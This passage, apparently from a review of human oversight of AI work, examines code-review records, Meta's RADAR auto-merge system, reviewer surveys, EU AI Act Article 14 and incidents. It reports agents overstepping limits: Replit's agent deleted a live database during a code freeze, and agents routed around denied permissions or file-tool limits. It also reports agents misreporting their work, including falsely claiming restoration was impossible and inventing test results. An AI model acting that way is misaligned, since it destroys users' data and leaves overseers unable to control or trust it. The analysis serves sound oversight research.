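Suppose the clerk catches 60% of the AI's errors and the company notices half of the rest before the batch leaves at five o'clock. If the clerk still checks as carefully as before, wrong payments would fall from 40% of the AI's errors to 20%. But people who know they can still stop a payment may approve it faster, and some of the errors the company notices during the hold would then be ones the clerk would otherwise have caught.

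None of the experiments above measured this effect or compared staging or undo with a system that lacked them. A company could test a hold by giving it to a random half of its clerks. It would need to count both the wrong drafts each group approves and the wrong payments that reach the bank, because a hold could increase the first number while reducing the second.

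## Records of code review in repositories and companies

Experiments can measure a catch rate because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Records of ordinary work cover far more decisions, made by people with real deadlines, but usually nobody knows which were mistakes. Programming has some of the richest records, because sites such as GitHub keep a history of every pull request. In 2026 several research teams used these histories to find out who reviews the code that AI agents write. Other studies that year used company records, including one of a system at Meta that decides which changes need a human reviewer.

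### What the records contain

A GitHub record shows who opened a pull request, who commented on it, whether anyone approved it or asked for changes, and when someone merged it into the main code. A company can link this history to its own logs, which show who used an AI tool, which changes developers later reversed, and which caused failures for users.

None of these records shows how carefully anyone read the code. One maintainer may study an agent's change for half an hour, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting, while another may type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") after ten seconds. A study that treats pull requests without comments as unreviewed will therefore overstate how many nobody checked.

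A comment on a pull request may not be a review. People often write instructions to the agent itself, such as telling it to fix a failing test. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that such instructions made up 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones in the same projects. Authorship records can also be wrong. The researchers had to remove 1,044 pull requests from their human-written sample because bots or AI agents had created them.

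### How often people review agent-written code

Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents, to study popular GitHub projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

| Recorded review | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
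| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

About 71% of the agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but AI alone carried out more than half of those reviews. People took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written pull requests, about the same share as for human-written ones (31%). In a wider set of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

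*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. On average across projects, 34.5% of merged agent-written changes and 30.5% of merged human-written ones had no human review. These averages weight every project equally, regardless of how many changes it had. Unlike Duma's study, this one covers only merged changes and counts a comment by the change's own author as human review.

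When every change has equal weight, the share of merged agent-written changes without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the steady 14% for human-written changes. Many projects apparently began by merging agents' work unchecked and later treated it like other code. Where projects skipped review, they skipped it most for agent-written tests (69%) and least for bug fixes (25%). This resembles selective review, although a bad test can later hide faults in other code.

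The trend is compatible with the study by Yu and colleagues, in which people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and commented less, because a project can review more of its changes while checking each one less thoroughly. The reviewers in the study also became about half as likely to request changes, and the median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The longer time probably reflects a backlog, since people who were reading more closely would be unlikely to comment less.

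### Whether the person who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer

Many software teams require someone other than the author to review each change. It isn't obvious who counts as the author of an agent-written change. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged changes by who took part in the discussion, again averaging across projects.

| People who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
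| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The rate of independent review for agent-written changes depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If it counts as the author, the person who prompted it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If it counts as a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the rate drops to about 25%, roughly half the rate for human-written changes.

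Each view is right about some kinds of error. The person who prompted the agent did not write the code, so they can notice the agent's mistakes, and they know what the change was supposed to do. But if they asked for the wrong thing, they will probably approve it. They also want the change merged, and may have read the agent's account of why it works. Similarly, a clerk who asks an AI to draft a payment can still catch the $18,400 misreading. But some companies separate requesting a payment from approving it so that no employee can pay a friend's firm, and they lose that protection if the clerk does both.

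The coding agents Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from a bot account, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the person running them. Unless researchers correct for this, the same check by the same person can look like outside review with one product and self-review with another.

### Why a merge rate does not measure correctness

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared the outcomes of agent-written pull requests reviewed by people, by AI, or by both. They used 2,456 pull requests on which reviewers had commented without formally approving or requesting changes. Developers merged 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed and 45% of the 281 that only AI had reviewed. Where both took part, the rate was between 61% and 68%. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not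 replace them.

The comparison is weak evidence for that advice. People decide what to merge, and they tend to comment on changes that interest them, so a pull request with comments only from an AI may be one that the maintainers ignored. Of the pull requests that only an AI had reviewed, 20% were still open, compared with 10% of those that only people had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues also blame unhelpful AI comments, because in 60% of the abandoned AI-reviewed pull requests, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. They did not make the same count for merged pull requests, so it isn't clear that the unhelpful comments affected the outcome.

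Even a fair comparison of merge rates would not show which reviewers were better, because a lower rate could mean stricter checking. If 30 of 100 changes are faulty, a perfect reviewer lets 70 through, while one who approves everything lets through all 100.

Someone has to run merged changes to find out whether they work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged fixes from pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. The claimed improvement held for six of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could run, but they used a looser test for these, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

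Qi and colleagues also compared 625 merged fixes with 480 rejected ones. The two groups differed little in the type of problem, the presence of tests or the measurements in the description. They differed much more in the project's history. Acceptance ranged from 33% in projects that had merged few of their earlier agent-written pull requests to 84% in those that had merged nearly all of them.

In one case, Devin reported cutting a calendar function's running time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test, another approved the change, and the first maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. The claim may well be true, but the approval adds little evidence for it because nobody reported repeating the measurement.

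### Testing AI reviewers on known bugs

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used project records to test whether AI agents could catch known bugs in code review. They searched project histories for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked the agents to review that pull request. The test included 1,000 of these tasks from 98 open-source projects.

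The best agent found the bug in 71.9% of tasks, counting only its five most important comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The 64.2% figure is more useful because those bugs had got past whatever review the project did, and an extra AI reviewer could have stopped many of them.

The first group contains only bugs that people caught before the merge, and the second only bugs that they missed, so these figures can't show whether AI reviewers are better than people. The test also doesn't count false alarms, so it gives a catch rate but no false-correction rate. On 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, the AI reviewers' performance was up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

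AI reviewers are improving fast. The best score rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July. The pull requests that Chowdhury and colleagues studied predate both models, so their results may not apply well to current AI reviewers.

Giving a person an AI's review does not necessarily combine the strengths of both. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

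### Review load and later faults

Reverts and failures in use are better evidence of a change's quality than merges, but they are still imperfect. Developers sometimes revert a sound change as a precaution, and they can fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had nearly reached its goal and labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. AI reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet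 the rates of reversions and later fixes stayed flat.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking review load with faults, and it offers some reassurance. But if developers reverse 2% of changes, doubling monthly merges from 1,000 to 2,000 could expose users to 40 bad changes instead of 20. Some faults from the busiest months may also have surfaced after the study ended. AI review expanded over the same period, so the flat rates don't show that people can review twice as many changes without missing more faults. Company-wide totals also can't show whether the busiest reviewers missed more faults than their colleagues.

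Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, analysed 3.52 million changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026, with a detailed comparison of C++ code. Compared with human-written changes, AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many comments that the author had to resolve before merging, and they failed to build about 1.3 times as often. Once merged, however, they were reverted about 0.9 times as often.

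One explanation is that reviewers and automatic checks removed the additional faults. The data fit this, but they don't separate the effect of reviewers from that of the checks. AI-generated changes were also much larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33, so reviewers had more to comment on. Some problems got through without causing reversions, because nobody has an urgent reason to reverse code that works but wastes memory. Over the year, computing cost grew by about 31% for functions written mostly by AI and 25% for those written mostly by people, and the gap in memory use was wider.

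An average for all AI-written code can also hide large differences between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents and finds that they differ more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

Companies that sell tools for managing software development report larger increases. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and reports that 31% more pull requests merged without review and that incidents per pull request more than tripled. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) uses newer data, in which merges without review rose by 76% but incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%. If skipped reviews were the main cause of incidents, the increase in incidents should have grown along with the increase in unreviewed merges.

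The newer data also show a 125% rise in monthly incidents. If all these figures cover the same teams and period, the number of pull requests must have nearly doubled, which would account for most of the additional incidents. The percentages are relative changes, so a 76% rise could be from 5% of merges to 9% or from 40% to 70%. Faros compares organisations as their use of AI grows, and during that time they may also have hired, launched products or started recording incidents more thoroughly. The average pull request also grew by 72%. These reports are useful leads for researchers with access to the underlying records, but they do not establish that less review caused more failures.

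### RADAR at Meta

Meta has tried selective review on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges some low-risk changes automatically and leaves the rest to human reviewers.

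RADAR first decides whether a change is eligible, with different rules for different sources:

- For bulk edits that follow fixed rules, people approve the rule once, and the individual edits then skip both the risk score and AI review.
- For bulk edits written by AI, every change has to pass the later checks.
- Meta's AI coding tool, RACER, works from stored instructions for tasks such as removing unused code. A set of instructions qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reversed them. Daily limits also apply.
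- For changes written by people, the author needs a suitable role and has to belong to a team rota that responds to failures.

RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules and anything that requires additional reviews.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each change is to cause a production incident, and RADAR compares this risk score with a threshold. Changes from RACER instructions with a good record typically qualify if they are among the safest 50%, and changes from other AI sources if they are among the safest 20%. Human-written changes must by default be among the safest 5%. Parts of the company can set their own thresholds, and one effectively ignores the score for AI-written changes.

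A language model then reads the code. It approves a change only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or a complicated change sends the work to a person. Automatic checks, including the usual software tests, can also block a change.

An approved AI-written change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during that time. This corresponds to level six on the ten-level scale of automation. The author of an approved human-written change can merge it immediately. A person later reviews some of these changes, but not those that pass stricter criteria.

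RADAR, which examined only some of the changes at Meta, had reviewed 535,290 and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, after which the approval rate reached 60%. Adams and colleagues do not give the earlier rate.

Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. RADAR chooses changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't measure the effect of its review alone. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the flagged changes would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, even if every change got the same review. The careful choice of authors and tasks could widen the gap further.

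The published rates also count all the changes RADAR reviewed in the denominator, including those it did not merge. If only merged changes could cause faults, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, but still well below the rates for other changes.

More direct evidence comes from Meta's experts, who examined all the incidents. The paper's wording is unclear, but they seem to have judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The company's own staff made this judgement in hindsight, and it does not cover smaller faults. To measure those, Meta could send a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and count the faults they find.

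The time saved is also uncertain. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to complete a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Simple changes would probably have moved faster anyway, and the paper does not give the full statistical model for the comparison.

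Meta's other scheme, in which authors review their own low-risk changes, had a higher reversion rate than ordinary review, so labelling changes low-risk does not guarantee a low reversion rate. Comparing this scheme with RADAR doesn't prove that RADAR's checks are better than an author's, because the two schemes select different changes.

### Comparing the records with the experiments

Evidence from an experiment and from work records suggests that people check less as they see more AI output. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and Yu's records show a similar change over months of ordinary work.

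They also show that similar kinds of errors are hard to catch. At Google, code that wasted memory and computing time passed review. In Qi's sample, nearly half of the merged fixes changed the program's behaviour on untested inputs. A reviewer can't see either problem just by checking that the code looks sensible and the tests pass. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they trusted code that had passed its automatic checks. Most of Beck's participants missed the error that required them to apply a definition.

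The evidence on workload is harder to reconcile. The experiments suggest that reviewers with twice as much to check should miss more, yet the reversion rate did not rise at the company that He and colleagues studied. Its tests and AI reviewers may have caught what people missed. Or people may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reversions. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so the combined result would have been nearly the same without their attention.

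The experiments also suggest that RADAR might help Meta's reviewers catch a larger share of the faults in the changes they still see. Removing the safest changes from the queue makes faults more common in the rest, and radiologists and baggage screeners miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. Meta has not reported measuring this benefit.

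## Practitioner surveys and reports of failures

Repositories record that someone approved a change, but not what that person wanted to see before approving it. Researchers have asked reviewers about this, and the reviewers describe stricter checking than the experiments suggest. Reports of failures describe what people could see, and what the software let them stop, when an AI's mistake got through.

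### What reviewers say they require

*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered the main questions twice, once about changes written by a person and once about changes written mainly by an AI. Of the 239, 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving an AI-written change, 27.6% wanted about the same and 11.3% wanted less.

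The researchers also asked what reviewers usually do when part of a change is probably fine but they don't have time to verify it.

| Usual response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
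| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The largest shift was towards blocking, which delays a sound change but does not spoil it.

Respondents also gave different reasons for approving human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, the most common reason was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written changes, 23.8% gave that reason, and 55.2% said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves. Yet more respondents run or inspect the tests when an AI wrote the code (65.0%, compared with 52.1%). These answers are compatible because an AI can write a test that repeats the mistake in its own code. A reviewer may learn something from running such a test without treating a pass as enough to approve the change.

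The survey probably exaggerates the contrast. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page as the one about AI-generated changes, and respondents knew that the researchers were comparing the two. They may also have pictured larger or riskier changes when they thought of AI.

### Who does the extra work

An agent can produce a change with little effort, but somebody still has to find out what the change is for and whether it works. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers decide whether to take on that work. The same four researchers wrote both papers. Each paper started with 261 responses and kept 239, and the counts for each of the main countries match, so the papers evidently describe one survey. The second adds detail to the first but does not independently confirm it.

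Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Before they start a review, two thirds want the tests to pass, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. If an AI-written change has a vague, generic description, 64.9% are more likely to postpone or skip it. Only 19.2% said they apply the same conditions for starting a review whoever wrote the code.

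Many respondents would want further explanation of a change even if it passed its tests. For a change meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% would probably accept a person's version without further explanation once the tests passed, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. For changes meant to improve speed, the figures were 23.0% and 12.1%. This suspicion has some basis, since Qi and colleagues found untested side effects in merged speed fixes.

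The equivalent problem in the invoice software is an employee forwarding an AI-drafted payment without a purchase order. The clerk then has to find out who ordered the goods, which the employee could have looked up in a minute. A form that rejects drafts without an order number would make the employee look it up instead.

In 54 of 195 substantive comments, respondents described their feedback on AI-written changes as blunter or less like teaching. One said they had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unmodified AI output. This may save reviewers time, but newcomers who used AI and wanted to learn get less help.

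### What users say about permission prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* combines interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

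Most said they check some requests more carefully than others. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. Many would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). These habits can work. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main drive on a Windows computer, and said they question such requests and would rather do any necessary deletion themselves.

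But selective attention depends on recognising risky requests, and the wording of a prompt may not reveal the risk. Respondents seemed to know that their view was limited. Although 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 62.6% sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed.

### Stated standards and observed behaviour

The surveys and the experiments involved different people, so nobody can compare a respondent's answers with that person's own behavior. But if the 47.7% who say they read prompts carefully caught every dangerous command and everyone else caught none, the catch rate would be about 48%, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%. Either people read less carefully than they say, or they often miss dangerous commands even when they read carefully.

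*Let the Agent Do It?* summarises an experiment by Yan that supports the same conclusion. 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules stopped fewer of the actions that went beyond the agent's task than the other two methods did. People in this group had set most of their rules to "ask", which prompted them for a decision, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

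Analyses of code review records conflict. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites another in which developers merged AI-co-authored pull requests faster and with fewer recorded comments. These measures don't show whether reviewers asked for better evidence, as they say they do.

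Reviewers could be reporting their standards honestly and still miss errors. The 43.9% who said they would block a change were answering a question about a doubt they had already noticed. A reviewer who misreads plausible code has no doubt and so has no reason to block it. A team that tells reviewers to block anything they are unsure of will therefore still miss these errors.

Limits that a user intends but does not enforce can fail in a similar way. A user may resolve never to show an agent sensitive data but let it run any Python program without asking, as many Claude Code users do. Unless something else restricts the agent, it can then open any file the user can.

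### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack the agent and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

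Problems with human review contributed to the failures in 105 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with six involving both. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that job, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Other parts of the system contributed more often. The model made a mistake in 168 reports, and the software around it failed to contain the agent in 218. In 77, the agent got past limits on its file tools by running ordinary system commands. In 38, the model ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context window during a long session. Better prompts for the user would not by themselves fix any of these faults.

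The researchers also looked at what happened after harm or a demonstrated attack, leaving out reports that lacked the relevant detail. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but in 40% they could not recover everything. People rarely report damage they never notice, so 83% is probably too high. Even so, many users could recognise the damage but saw it too late. In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. A user who relies on the agent's closing summary can therefore miss the damage.

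The same paper tests a form of staging. Its file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them, and asks permission before the agent opens sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS while interrupting users less. These results are good evidence that staging leaves time for correction, but they do not establish that a person would spot the three remaining problems.

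### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a clear instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

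According to Tom's Hardware, the agent's later messages described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and rated its severity at 95 out of 100. They also gave panic as the reason. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of why it acted. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual.

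Lemkin's instruction was meant to create a validation step, but it was only text for the model to follow, and the software did not enforce it. The same was true of the code freeze. The agent also had write access to the live database, the fault that Wang and colleagues emphasise.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and announced several changes, including automatic separation of development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake during development could not reach customers' data. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. Separating the databases is the strongest of these protections because it works even if nobody is paying attention.

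### The government report with invented references

In the Deloitte Australia case, people signed off on incorrect output. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. News reports described these as apparent AI errors.

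An outsider, Sydney University health and welfare law researcher Chris Rudge, alerted the media to the problem, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). On 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* reported academics' suspicions that Deloitte had used AI, and a letter from the Department of Finance records a discussion with the firm three days later. A deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to check every reference and citation and to give a "personal assurance" that the corrected report would be verified before delivery.

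The department published a revised version in early October. Deloitte sent the department's secretary a formal apology on 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). CFO Dive reports that the firm repaid more than A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract value.

Someone could have stopped the report at at least two points: before Deloitte delivered it and before the department published it. Both checks were too weak to catch the faulty references. Reviewing a report as a whole is a poor way to find this kind of error, because a reader can judge the argument sensible without opening any of the sources. The department's later request made each reference a separate item to review, and the reviewer had only to check whether the paper exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Software can check that a paper exists by looking up its title, but someone still has to read the judgment to confirm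 what the court said.

### The engineer who followed an agent's advice

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

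The AI's advice affected the website only through an engineer, who made an error of commission by following it. Showing the wiki page and its date beside the advice might have exposed the problem, which a fluent answer with no source would have hidden. In response, Amazon required additional reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer may know that the wiki is out of date, but one who relies on the same page could repeat the mistake.

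### Someone to answer for the result

A company may want a person involved even where the AI makes fewer errors, because somebody has to take responsibility for the errors that remain. Deloitte could apologise, correct its report and return money, none of which its AI could do on its own behalf.

In the survey of 239 practitioners, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. About a third wanted the submitter of AI-written code to state that they could explain and maintain it, twice the share for human-written code. But respondents were no more interested in having a named maintainer for AI-written code than for human-written code. They seem to want someone who understands the change, and naming a maintainer does not guarantee that.

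Some open-source projects have begun to require human involvement in AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, distinguishes several roles that a person can have in an automated decision. Besides correcting errors, a person may be there to give reasons, bear responsibility, slow the process down or treat the people affected with respect. For example, someone refused a loan may want to explain their circumstances to a person even if the software's decision was accurate.

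These reasons support having a responsible person, but not necessarily a validation step. A finance director is responsible for thousands of payments without approving each one. A clerk who must approve an invoice every 20 seconds cannot do much checking, and disciplining that clerk for every wrong payment shifts the blame without making the payments more accurate.

### What Article 14 requires

The law can also require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This legal category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,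 training and authority.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness alone may do little, since urging people to pay attention did not help in the vigilance experiments. A company that wants effective oversight would have to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

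Most of Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, so a person does not have to approve every output. Its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, does require validation. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Ordinary invoice software probably falls outside the high-risk category.

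These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has said exactly who the overseer should be or how to enforce the duty. Requiring a person also does not ensure that the person does the work. McClune cites a report that several contractors paid to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading.

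Crootof and colleagues warn of a more general mistake, in which lawmakers notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it without asking whether the two will work well together. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system. The meta-analyses, which found no synergy on average, support that concern.

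### The case against constant approval

Some companies now argue against relying on human approval. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports him saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, then do an acceptable job, and soon do a poor one. He compared them with nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. When people take shortcuts and nothing bad happens, the shortcuts become normal.

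Brandwine's argument rests on experience and analogy, but it is consistent with the decline that Anthropic measured over a session. Others have reached similar conclusions. The Next Web quotes a Google Cloud executive describing a move to AI-led security work that people oversee, and an IBM statement that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the problem of scale, because companies may soon run thousands of agents.

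Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the log records that it acted on behalf of a particular employee, who remains responsible for the result. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. The Next Web notes that none of this is foolproof. Brandwine describes agents that were asked to upgrade a database and fixated on deleting and rebuilding it. When the software denied them permission, they looked for another way to achieve the same result. Brandwine reports much better results from also telling the agent why the action would cause harm, but gives no figures.

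People are also held responsible only after the harm is done. If an agent pays a fraudster, the company can use the log to identify the employee who set the agent up, but the money has already gone. Employees who know they can be identified may set up agents more carefully, though these reports don't measure how much more.

Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon has a commercial reason to hold this view. It sells services for running agents, and customers will run fewer agents if a person has to approve every action. The argument could still be sound, but Amazon's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

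Amazon uses and recommends human review more than the headlines suggest. Its retail business added senior-engineer reviews three months before Brandwine's interview. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends letting agents read data freely, having one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. In a separate post on coding agents, AWS recommends that a person approve pull requests before the code goes live. Brandwine's criticism concerns people who answer a rapid stream of prompts, whereas these reviews cover fewer decisions with more at stake.

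The AWS guidance also allows a reviewer to approve a type of action once, after which matching actions go ahead without a prompt. This spares the reviewer many routine prompts, but the one approval has to be right for every later matching action. For example, a clerk might safely approve all payments under $200 to a long-standing supplier's usual bank account. If the rule omitted the bank account, a fraudster who changed the account number on an invoice would receive the money without anyone being prompted.
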